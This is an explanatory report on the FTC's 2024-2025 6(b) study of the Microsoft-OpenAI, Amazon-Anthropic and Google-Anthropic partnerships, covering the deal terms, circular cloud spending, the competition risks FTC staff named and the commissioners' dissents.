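# The FTC's 6(b) study of Big Tech partnerships with AI developers

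## The three partnerships and the FTC's orders of January 2024

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer-protection law and, alongside the Department of Justice, competition law. In January 2024 it began a study of three partnerships between large technology companies and developers of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. Microsoft had partnered with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google had each partnered with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information from five companies, which were legally required to respond: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The demands are therefore called 6(b) orders, and the study is called a 6(b) study.

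On January 17, 2025, the FTC's Office of Technology published the study's results in a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report describes what the agreements contain and identifies three ways they could affect competition. It does not judge whether anyone broke the law, and its views are the staff's, not the Commission's.

### Why AI developers needed cloud providers

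Each partnership tied an AI developer, a company that trains large models, to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. FTC staff explained the tie by dividing the production of an AI product into four layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips, which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. The second is cloud computing, which lets customers rent those chips on demand in data centres with the networking, cooling and power to run them. The third is data and models. A developer trains a model on enormous datasets (Meta used over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, for Llama 3) and then adjusts it using human rankings of its answers. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots and features inside search engines and office software.

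A young developer lacks compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One of the cloud providers wrote that the quality of results was by then "mostly constrained" by the amount of compute available for training. Most start-ups could not build that capacity alone. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024 and Alphabet's $13 billion, while Amazon spent $30.5 billion in half a year.

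The cloud providers did more than rent out computing power, though. Amazon designs its own AI chips (Trainium and Inferentia), as do Google (Tensor Processing Units) and Microsoft (Maia), and customers can use these chips only through the designer's cloud. All three companies also train their own models and run model marketplaces, where cloud customers choose among models from several developers, including the host. So Amazon, for example, could be Anthropic's investor, supplier, distributor and competitor at the same time, which raised questions that an ordinary supply contract would not have.

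Staff took the size of the investments from press reports and company statements:

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-OpenAI | $13.75 billion | $13 billion in commitments as of September 30, 2024, plus a reported $750 million in October 2024 |
| Amazon-Anthropic | $8 billion | $4 billion by March 2024, plus $4 billion announced in November 2024 |
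| Google-Anthropic | $2.55 billion | $550 million from earlier in 2023, plus up to $2 billion agreed in October 2023 |

The figures in the table add up to $24.3 billion, including both money paid and money promised. Of that total, $4.75 billion came after September 2024, when the companies' submissions to the study ended. When the FTC issued its orders, the total was more than $15 billion, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Partnerships, Signaling Intensified Focus on Emerging Tech*, a client note by Lent, Martino and colleagues from the law firm Skadden.

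### Deals outside the merger rules

The FTC would normally learn of deals this large before they closed. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger or acquisition above a certain size must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days. Either agency can demand more documents, which lengthens the wait, and can ask a court to stop the deal.

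The duty to notify depends on what the buyer acquires. The Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, covers assets and "voting securities", defined as securities that let the holder vote for directors, either immediately or after conversion. It exempts debt and other obligations without such a vote, and stakes of up to 10 percent held solely as an investment. If the target is not a corporation, the buyer must report an interest that gives it control, according to a summary of the US rules by the International Competition Network (2018), an association of competition authorities. A promise to buy cloud services from one supplier fits none of these categories well. A company could therefore invest billions in a developer, become its main supplier and gain influence over its business without filing a notification.

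Microsoft seems to have been in roughly this position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), it took a right to almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a cap, instead of ordinary shares. An unnamed source told the newspaper that Microsoft had not reported the investment because it did not amount to control under US law. (Buyers do have to report controlling stakes in non-corporate entities, though the article says they never report stakes in such entities.) Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Lent and colleagues concluded that the companies had no duty to report any of the three investments.

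The deals were still subject to the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions of any size that may substantially lessen competition. Under the notice rules, an agency's failure to act does not bar a later challenge. Companies also cannot avoid filing by disguising a reportable deal, and the FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024) gives the penalty for failing to file as up to $51,744 a day. But when no notice is due, the agency loses the chance to review a deal early, when it is easiest to intervene.

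The FTC had tried to measure this blind spot before. In 2020 it used 6(b) orders to make Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft disclose acquisitions from 2010 through 2019 that they had not reported. In September 2021 the FTC announced that staff had found 616 worth at least $1 million each, excluding patent purchases and deals made only to hire people. Of these, 94 exceeded the size at which companies must normally report a deal, but did not have to be reported because they did not meet another reporting criterion or were exempt. Another nine would have exceeded that size if the price had included deferred or contingent pay for founders and key employees. FTC chair Lina Khan said the companies had been able to buy start-ups and whole engineering teams "largely outside of our purview". In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions*,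 Slaughter (2021) described a general problem: the Commission does not always know about all the transactions it should.

The AI partnerships resemble the 616 deals only loosely. Most of the 616 needed no notice because they were small, and 65 percent cost between $1 million and $25 million. A $13 billion investment is too large to be exempt for that reason, so if the AI deals fell outside the rules, it was because of their form.

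Concern about the cloud business had also been growing. The FTC asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023 and held a panel on it that May. On January 25, 2024, the day it announced the orders, it hosted a summit on AI with sessions on chips and cloud, data and models, and consumer applications. FTC staff later described two contributions to these events in a blog post about the study. A technology reporter relayed a start-up's question about how it was supposed to compete with OpenAI and its $13 billion of funding. A law professor at Vanderbilt University warned that large cloud providers could incorporate other companies' new ideas into their own products, and that this might harm innovation. Without the partnership contracts, the FTC had little evidence to test these opinions.

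### How a 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) allows the Commission to require companies to answer specific questions in writing, under oath if it so chooses, about their business, their management and their relations with other companies. The process starts with a resolution authorising compulsory demands. In this case the commissioners voted 3-0 to conduct the study and issue the orders. The cover letter bears the date January 24, 2024, and each company had 45 days from receipt to respond. (The procedure remains in use. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which went to providers of AI companions under a resolution of September 2025, follows the same sequence.)

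A company that receives an order may petition to limit or quash it, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers. If the company fails to comply, the agency can send a notice of default and go to court, and the company owes a penalty for each day after a 30-day grace period. The five companies in the AI study supplied information through September 2024, long after the 45 days had passed.

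The FTC (2024) promised in its cover letter to give the companies ten days' notice, subject to some statutory exceptions, before disclosing anything marked confidential. It also promised to report confidential commercial and financial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The second promise follows from Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, which lets the Commission publish what it learns when this serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential business information. The Commission may still share such material with other law-enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential.

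The study covers only three partnerships, but staff often wrote that "at least one" of them had a certain feature and blacked out the names. Readers cannot tell which partnerships have the feature, or whether it is peculiar to one deal or common to all three.

A law-enforcement investigation, by contrast, concerns a possible violation, and the agency usually keeps its existence secret. Investigators can use subpoenas, or civil investigative demands, which compel documents, testimony or written answers. If the Commission has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law, it may bring a complaint and seek an order or an injunction. The FTC can conduct a 6(b) study without suspecting anyone of a violation, and the resulting report is not legally binding.

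Companies answering the 6(b) questions still had good reason to think that an enforcement case might follow. When it announced the orders, the FTC said that findings from such studies can inform its future actions, and Lent and colleagues recalled that Khan had praised the 6(b) power as a way to uncover existing violations. The commissioners had also voted, again 3-0, for a separate resolution authorising compulsory demands in investigations of AI. In the accompanying release, the FTC mentioned the risk that "one or just a few companies control the essential inputs".

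### The five specifications

The orders followed one template, with a blank for the partner's name. FTC staff called the template's five specifications "narrow", which is a fair description of some of them.

1. The agreements, with all term sheets, schedules and side letters, and an explanation of each strategic rationale that the company or its people had discussed. The contracts would fill the gaps left by press releases. The rationales could show whether a cloud provider saw its stake as a financial bet, as a way to win a large customer, or as access to technology it did not have.

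2. The extent of each company's interaction with, and influence over, its partner. This took in decisions on launching and dropping products, on prices, on access and on staff, as well as the subjects, dates and participants of regular meetings and any rights to board seats. Here the FTC was looking for influence that does not depend on voting shares, which is just what the notice rules are apt to miss.

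3. Analyses prepared by or for senior management on the likely effects of the deal, including effects on competition, on other companies and on the company's own plans to invest or retrench. An executive's forecast is not proof of an effect, but it can reveal what the company hoped for. One worry at the time, which an analyst put to the Los Angeles Times, was that Microsoft might cut back its own AI research because it had OpenAI's. A document about retrenchment would bear directly on that.

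4. Senior-management documents since January 1, 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, limits on the partner's freedom to set prices and terms, competitive conditions in cloud and generative AI, the use of cloud computing in AI products, and the company's willingness to supply others. This is much the broadest request. It is also the one most likely to produce evidence of foreclosure, which means weakening a rival by denying it something it needs, such as compute, or charging it more.

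5. Everything the company had given to any other government body, in the United States or abroad, in connection with an inquiry into the same matters. Several foreign authorities were looking at the partnerships too, and the FTC could check whether the companies had told them the same story.

### The limits of the design

FTC staff kept the study small to finish it quickly. Some 6(b) projects, such as the agency's work on tobacco, have run for decades, and the AI market was changing while the orders were still open. The FTC picked the three partnerships because public reporting suggested they were the largest. It left out Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral. It also left out a newer kind of arrangement, in which a large company hires a start-up's leading people and licenses its technology without buying the start-up, as Microsoft did with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google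 with Character.AI.

A more serious gap is that every recipient was a party to one of the deals. The FTC sent no orders to rival AI developers, smaller cloud providers, chip makers such as Nvidia or business customers. Those companies would know whether compute had become harder to get or a model harder to sell. For example, staff could tell that some of the developers' discounts on compute were much larger than certain advertised ones, but the study did not cover whether other big customers had privately negotiated something similar.

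The evidence comes largely from the top of each company, because two of the five requests covered only documents prepared by or for senior management. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, although staff also used public information up to January 2025. Staff described their work as neither a formal legal nor economic analysis, and they used "market" in its everyday sense. In an antitrust case, the FTC would generally have to define the market and show harm within it, which would require evidence from the companies that received no order.

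## What the staff report found in the agreements

FTC staff had contracts and internal documents from the five companies, as well as facts that newspapers or the companies had already published. They generally named a company only when they relied on the published facts. In its press release, the FTC sorted the terms of the agreements into five groups: equity and revenue sharing, influence and exclusivity, commitments to buy cloud services, exchanges of resources and information, and the expansion of existing products.

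The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the same three partnerships under merger law. Its decisions tie many of the terms to particular companies and so supply some of the names that FTC staff withheld, although the CMA also redacted some passages.

### Equity, revenue and the possibility of a takeover

Each cloud provider stood to gain if its partner prospered, but the stakes took different forms. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Google had bought its shares in several rounds and had also lent Anthropic money through convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon invested its first $4 billion through two convertible notes, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s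 partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (2025), by the lawyers Weber and Levesque, adds that such notes need no US merger notification until they convert.

Citing public sources, staff put the cap on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits at $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed by September 2024. Staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of ownership Microsoft had. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), each investor's return was capped at a multiple of its investment, and anything above that went to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI.

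Revenue sharing can pay a provider much sooner than profit sharing, since a developer may have large sales and no profit. Press reports indicated that all three partnerships included revenue sharing, and that it could cover sales through the developer's own API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use its models directly. A provider with that right earns money even from customers who bypass its cloud. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership, but staff blacked out the details. The CMA found that Microsoft and OpenAI shared revenue with each other.

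At least some of the companies also recognised in their documents that a cloud provider might acquire its partner outright, while others were less receptive to the idea. Staff redacted the most specific passage, so readers cannot tell whether any company planned an acquisition or was only listing possible outcomes.

The CMA's summary of its Amazon decision, also titled *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, describes Amazon's right of first notification about any potential change of control at Anthropic, which would let Amazon make a counteroffer within a certain time. This is weaker than an option to buy, because nothing in the CMA's description obliges Anthropic to accept, but it would still give Amazon a chance to stop a rival from taking control of Anthropic.

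### Influence, exclusivity and parity

An investor without votes can still influence a developer. FTC staff found in company documents that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and that at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. According to the CMA, Amazon and Google each had consultation rights that let them advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". Google's right came from a side letter whose first version dated from October 2022.

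In practice, these rights may have given Google little influence over Anthropic. The CMA noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and it found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy. The two companies were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters.

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and its voting rights gave it little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. Yet the UK's Competition and Markets Authority saw instances in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. The contractual rights that make up most of what the FTC published are therefore a poor guide to who influenced whom.

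In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which it gave up in July 2024. FTC staff cited press reports that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI. Reid Hoffman had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right.

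Exclusivity was clearest in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, where it was public. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. The CMA found that OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure. Microsoft loosened the arrangement in January 2025, days after the staff report came out. By contrast, Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google were non-exclusive for both computing and distribution, though Amazon was its primary cloud provider.

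Parity is a subtler restriction that lets a developer deal with others so long as the investor's cloud gets treatment at least as good. One provider said it had sought from its partner the same release dates for models and updates, which it called its "core ask", as well as the same features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. Pay matters because salespeople will steer customers towards the channel that earns them more commission.

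Staff reported that at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own API. The developer therefore can't reserve a substantially better version for its own service, and it may have to delay releases. Suppose it finishes a model in March, but the partner needs until May to add it to its model marketplace. Without the clause, customers who wanted the model during those two months would have to buy it from the developer, which would deal with them directly and might keep more of the revenue. With the clause, the developer has to wait until May, unless there is an exception for delays on the partner's side.

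Staff did not name the partnership with this clause. They added that similar provisions varied, but that more than one partnership limited the developer's freedom to share benefits with other cloud providers or companies.

### Cloud commitments and circular spending

Each developer had also promised to spend a set sum on its investor's cloud services. It could use the money to train models, to run them for customers or to store data. Staff took the amounts from public reporting:

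| Partnership | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft-OpenAI | "Billions" |
| Amazon-Anthropic | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment after Amazon's second $4 billion investment |
| Google-Anthropic | At least $3 billion |

The report's summary describes these commitments as a "large portion" of the provider's investment. That understates Anthropic's commitment to Google, which exceeds the $2.55 billion that Google had reportedly invested. Anthropic's commitments to its two investors came to at least $7 billion, while their reported investment before November 2024 was $6.55 billion. Anthropic would have to cover the difference, and all its other expenses, with money from customers or other investors. The figure for the Google commitment comes only from press reports. The CMA confirmed that Anthropic had made a compute commitment to Google but redacted the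 amount.

Staff called the arrangement "circular spending" because the developer spends investment money on the investor's cloud services. In effect, the provider gets some of its shares in the developer by supplying computing instead of cash. Staff thought providers might have used this to reduce their potential losses.

Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends $4 billion on the provider's cloud over the next five years. (These are the reported figures for Amazon's first investment in Anthropic.) Staff published no figure for the cost of delivering cloud services, so assume it is 60 cents per dollar of services sold. The provider gets its $4 billion back but spends $2.4 billion delivering the services, so it has paid a net $2.4 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion. In general, if it invests *I*, receives *S* in cloud spending and has a cost of *c* per dollar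 of services, its net outlay is *I* − (1 − *c*)*S*. This ignores the interest the provider forgoes by investing early and getting its money back slowly.

The provider saves the full $1.6 billion only if it had no other buyer for the capacity. If other customers would have paid the same $4 billion, the provider has given up $1.6 billion in profit on those sales, and the stake costs it the full $4 billion. If they would have taken half the capacity, it has given up $0.8 billion and the stake costs $3.2 billion. If the developer got a discount and other customers would have paid $5 billion for the same capacity, the stake costs $5 billion. In 2024 both Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so the true saving was probably well below the result of this simple calculation.

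One provider's documents said that its commitment had limited downside because it could resell the infrastructure built for its partner or use it internally. The provider expected to recover its capital spending even if the partner failed to raise more money. This is a good argument that the investment was fairly safe. But hardware that is easy to resell has other buyers, and circular spending saves the least when there are other buyers.

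Staff found documents suggesting that more than one company saw a link between the investment and the cloud contract. One provider, listing its strategic reasons for the partnership, put the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first. At least one of the companies had said publicly that the two were separate, and that different teams had decided on the investment and negotiated the cloud spending. These accounts are compatible, since separate teams can negotiate two halves of a deal that senior management sees as a whole. But the documents weaken any claim that the cloud revenue was incidental.

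### What else the partners exchanged

Developers needed computing power most, and they got it at a discount, in some cases one far larger than certain advertised discounts. Those advertised discounts varied widely. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI hardware for a three-year commitment, while an industry guide considered 6 percent reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and said in 2020 that the machine was one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. At least one company believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power to do so.

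More than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to the developer's core assets, such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or commercialise them. Microsoft's rights are the best documented. According to the CMA, it had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology, and both companies could sell products based on it, subject to restrictions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that his company could carry on by itself if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Amazon's licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services was non-exclusive.

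Providers had different ideas of what this access was for. One described its partnerships as a "bridge until our own model is competitive", meaning a temporary substitute for that model. A provider's executives also agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, which made the partnership a reason not to build their own model.

Employees carried much of this knowledge between the companies. At least one partnership allowed employees to join teams at the other company, develop products there and spend most of their time on the partner's work. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. The developers also benefited from regular meetings with their providers' engineers to fix problems that were blocking their work. An ordinary customer might have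 to pay extra for that level of support.

Providers also learned about their partners' businesses. At least one could see how many customers used its partner's own API, and staff described a provider that viewed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance information. One company called such financial information "very sensitive".

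Knowing what a leading developer would need next was also valuable to cloud providers, which have to decide years ahead where to build data centres and what to put in them. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", a phrase FTC staff repeated in their blog post. The provider expected that working closely with its partner would make its chips, networks and data centres more competitive.

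The partners had the same motive for designing chips together. Anthropic has publicly described working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future generations of Trainium, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip. The provider gets feedback from a demanding user, and the developer gets hardware better suited to its models. One participant estimated that the joint work had improved performance for the price. At least one provider also wanted to ensure that a major developer was not training its models solely on a competitor's chips.

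Training data could flow in either direction between partners. At least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, expecting this to speed up development. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, data from its partner's products. The cloud providers own search engines, office software and other services that hold text and images outsiders cannot collect. Staff did not establish how much of this data any developer received.

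Finally, the partnerships gave the developers a route to customers. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and office software, and Amazon reportedly chose Claude for its revamped Alexa voice assistant. The providers' model marketplaces also offered the developers' models to businesses that already used those clouds, which was one of the developers' aims. The providers gained more attractive marketplaces and some prestige. One provider wrote that its association with a developer's brand had drawn customers to its cloud.

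### What the redactions hide

Staff attributed consultation rights to "at least one partnership", but both Amazon and Google turned out to have them. Elsewhere, the redactions cover the most important words. Readers can tell, for instance, that one cloud provider had input on something at its partner, but not whether it was product launches, hiring or a minor administrative matter.

A harder problem is that readers cannot reconstruct any single contract from the published text. A parity clause, weekly revenue figures and the right to train on a partner's outputs would together give one provider a strong hold over a developer, but the same terms would be much less worrying if they were spread over three partnerships. The quotations are anonymous, so the "bridge" remark and the remark about spending twice could come from two rival companies, or from one company that changed its mind. Some quotations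 show only what a company wanted, such as the list of parity demands that one provider "sought" and may not have got in full.

Weber and Levesque think the anonymised descriptions are still helpful to the public. The descriptions show that certain kinds of terms existed, which outsiders could previously only suspect, but give little information about how strong or common those terms were.

The CMA disclosed Amazon's right to make a counteroffer for Anthropic in the summary of its decision. In the full text, published in October 2024, it replaced those words with empty brackets because it had agreed to delete material that the companies considered confidential. Someone who read only the full text would know that Amazon could consult with Anthropic's management, but not that it could also try to outbid a buyer.

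## The competition risks that staff named, and the objections

After describing the contracts, FTC staff named three "areas to watch": access to compute and talent, switching costs, and sensitive information. For each one, they explained how a partnership could weaken competition and cited company documents or public reports. They did not estimate how likely such harm was.

### Access to compute and talent

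A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer may gain by giving that developer's rivals worse access to the compute they need to train and run their models. If the provider turns the rivals away, charges them more or makes them wait, some of their customers may move to the developer it partly owns, and the provider then receives part of the extra profit. FTC staff wrote only that a provider "might consider" limiting access in this way.

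Whether a provider profits from refusing to sell compute to its partner's rival depends on what it gives up. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival developer wants to buy $100 million of compute, which would cost the provider $60 million to deliver. By refusing, the provider loses $40 million in profit. If its partner then earns an extra $25 million from the rival's former customers and the provider receives 30 percent of that, the provider gains $7.5 million, leaving a net loss of $32.5 million. But if another customer would rent the same chips at the same price, the provider loses nothing by refusing and keeps the $7.5 million. A provider therefore has the most reason to favour its partner when chips are scarce.

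Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many developers use to train their models, were scarce during the period of the study. An employee of one provider wrote that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" and that steep discounts for those customers were "driving hoarding behavior". In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed bursts of GPU capacity but could not commit to long contracts. Staff also cited press reports that developers were waiting months to rent AI chips.

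This is good evidence that start-ups were short of compute, but not that a provider withheld it to protect its partner. In a shortage, some customers go without regardless of who has invested in whom. The 2023 document also suggests an ordinary commercial reason, since most suppliers prefer customers who commit for years. Staff dated the press reports to late 2023, but the article they cited appeared in April 2023, months before Amazon invested in Anthropic. Staff also did not name the "few large customers", so readers cannot tell whether the provider's own partner was one of them.

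Staff also suggested that the partnerships' own computing needs "may have, at times," left providers with little capacity for other customers. This is more plausible because it requires no plan to harm rivals. A provider that has promised a large number of chips to one developer has fewer to rent to others. But lasting harm would require the shortage to continue and other clouds to be unable to fill the gap. Staff did not know whether the provider that had turned start-ups away in 2023 could serve them a year later.

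The contracts could also hurt rival cloud providers. A developer that must buy its compute from its investor is a large customer that other clouds cannot win. Without such customers, they may be unable to afford new data centres, which would leave all developers with fewer places to rent chips. This would happen only if the tied developers made up a large share of demand, and the study did not measure their share. At least one developer, Anthropic, bought compute from both Amazon and Google.

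There is less evidence on talent. One company wrote that only "a few groups in the world" understood how to train a large language model. Staff called it an open question whether the partnerships would concentrate such people in a few firms. Their examples came from deals other than these partnerships, after which the heads of Inflection, Character.AI and Adept took senior jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, respectively.

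### Switching costs

FTC staff thought the partnerships could turn developers into long-term cloud customers, even after the agreements had ended. A developer has less bargaining power if moving to another cloud would cost too much. Its provider can then raise prices or offer worse service when the contract comes up for renewal, and rival clouds have little reason to compete for the developer's business.

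Some of the costs of switching cloud providers come from the contracts. Anthropic reportedly promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, so it could not save that money by moving to a cheaper supplier during that time. Exclusivity rules out a second supplier. Staff added that a developer might accept a longer commitment than it wanted because the same negotiation brought it capital. Many clouds also charge "egress fees" for moving data out, which could be expensive for a company with a lot of training data.

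Other obstacles to switching are technical. Code written with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, works only on Nvidia's chips, and code written with Neuron, Amazon's equivalent, works only on Amazon's. A developer that changes chips has to rewrite the code that interacts with them directly. Amazon rents out its chips only through its own cloud, so a developer that relies on them can't change clouds without also changing chips. A developer that uses CUDA is tied to Nvidia but can move its software to any cloud that offers Nvidia's chips.

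Staff's main example of a slow move was OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Microsoft's Azure. In December 2020, 17 months later, someone changed OpenAI's public code and labelled the change "move to azure", which staff took to suggest that the migration was still going on. This is weak evidence because the code belonged to GPT-2, an older model, and OpenAI may already have moved the systems it depended on.

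The CMA had better evidence. It found that Microsoft's control of compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds, which is an actual harm from being tied to one provider. But in January 2025 Microsoft gave up full exclusivity in favour of a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, but it let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere. This made possible the Stargate Project, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

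Anthropic seems to have been in less danger. The CMA thought it had arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. A developer that already runs its models on two clouds has already incurred some of the cost of switching. Switching costs would do serious harm only if they exceeded what a developer could gain by moving and came from the partnership itself, since any large cloud customer pays to move its data and rewrite its software.

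### Sensitive information

All three cloud providers sell their own models, which compete with their partners' models, and the partnerships gave them information that an ordinary competitor would not have. A provider could use a developer's research to improve its own models, or use the developer's sales figures to decide which products to copy. The developer would then earn less from its inventions and might invest less in new ones.

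The companies were aware of the problem. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. FTC staff found a document describing the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Another provider wrote that a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models than if it waited for its own models to mature. At least one provider's board had seen forecasts of its partner's revenue.

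A provider can also see which models customers use in its model marketplace, and how much. At least one provider compared use of its own models with use of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results. This affects even developers with no partnership. Microsoft said in 2024 that its marketplace had nearly 1,700 models.

Staff had firmer evidence on information sharing than on compute, because the documents show that information reached the providers, though not that anyone was harmed as a result. For harm to occur, the information would have to reach the people who build the provider's models, include something they could not easily have learned elsewhere, and weaken the developer as a competitor. In a blog post, FTC staff listed how providers share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams as a question for future work. Without an answer, it is hard to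 say how serious the risk is. Customers might even benefit for a while if a provider learned enough to offer a good model of its own.

### The case for the deals

Supporters of the partnerships judge them against what the developers could have done without a large company's money, chips and business customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic could not have grown without this help, the deals created competitors to models such as Google's Gemini. The CMA accepted part of this argument, writing that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster and more widely.

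The companies made the same case while European regulators reviewed the deals. Microsoft said its partnership had "fostered more AI innovation and competition, while preserving independence for both companies", according to Fortune (2024). Amazon said that by investing in Anthropic it was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", as quoted in Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*. Anthropic told the press, including the East Anglian Daily Times, that it was an independent company.

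CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, defended the Amazon-Anthropic deal in a submission to the CMA. It said the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors in foundation model development, and called it implausible that the two companies had a share of 25 percent or more. But the number of competitors is a poor measure of competition to build the most advanced models if only a few developers can surpass the best existing ones, as one company in the FTC study believed.

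The benefits are real, but most of them come from the money and the compute. It is less clear that developers also had to accept exclusivity, parity clauses or weekly revenue reporting, though the providers might not have invested without such terms. FTC staff did not know whether developers could have obtained capital and compute on their own, and said the benefits would not remove concerns about lock-in. By October 2024 OpenAI could raise $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. But it was famous by then, partly because of what it had built with Microsoft's money, so we can't infer from this what it could have obtained in 2019.

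### What a legal case would need

An antitrust agency could challenge a partnership's investment as an acquisition under the Clayton Act, or its contract terms under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and the use of exclusionary conduct to gain or keep a monopoly. US courts assessing an exclusive contract generally consider how much of the market it closes to rivals, for how long, and whether its benefits justify it.

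The answer depends heavily on how the agency defines the market. OpenAI's purchases might be a large share of spending on rented AI chips but a tiny share of spending on cloud computing. The agency would also have to consider substitutes. If a start-up that Microsoft turned away could rent similar chips from Oracle at a similar price, the refusal did the start-up little harm. FTC staff listed substitutes among the factors that would matter, along with the importance of the product and the state of competition among cloud providers and among developers. They also said an assessment would need facts from companies outside the study. For example, a start-up could describe what it did after a provider refused it, and a smaller cloud provider could say whether it had lost a bid because of an exclusive contract.

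Staff said they had done no such analysis. *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, concluded that these qualifications limit the staff report's use as a basis for enforcement, but still considered the report a strong indicator of how the agencies would view later cases.

### The commissioners' disagreement

The commissioners voted 5-0 to let staff publish the report, but two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the part on the "areas to watch". Each joined the other's statement.

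Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He wanted the FTC not to rush into regulating AI, but also to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to blunt a competitive threat. He objected that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future "or even about the partnerships themselves". He wrote that readers should skip the "areas to watch" or read them "with tremendous skepticism".

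Ferguson was right that the evidence could not support a forecast. All of the confidential documents came from parties to the deals, and staff could not show what had happened to anyone else. But staff made almost no forecasts. They wrote that the partnerships "could" affect access to compute and "may" increase switching costs, and they left several questions open. Ferguson thought this hedging supported his objection. He argued that if an analysis of the effects was beyond the report's scope, the Commission should not have published speculation about them.

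That is a fair criticism of the speculation, but the same pages also contain facts, including a note about GPU hoarding, the start-ups that one provider could not serve, and the provider that used marketplace data to make business decisions. A better criticism is that staff hedged too uniformly. They used "could" for all three risks, though several documents supported one and almost none supported another, and they never ranked them.

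Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious than staff. In the FTC press release, she said the report showed how such partnerships can lock developers in, "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. The claim about sensitive information has good support. The claim about start-ups goes beyond the evidence, because staff had not found that the partnerships caused the shortage of those inputs. She also spoke of big technology companies' partnerships in general, though staff had warned against applying their analysis to all such relationships.

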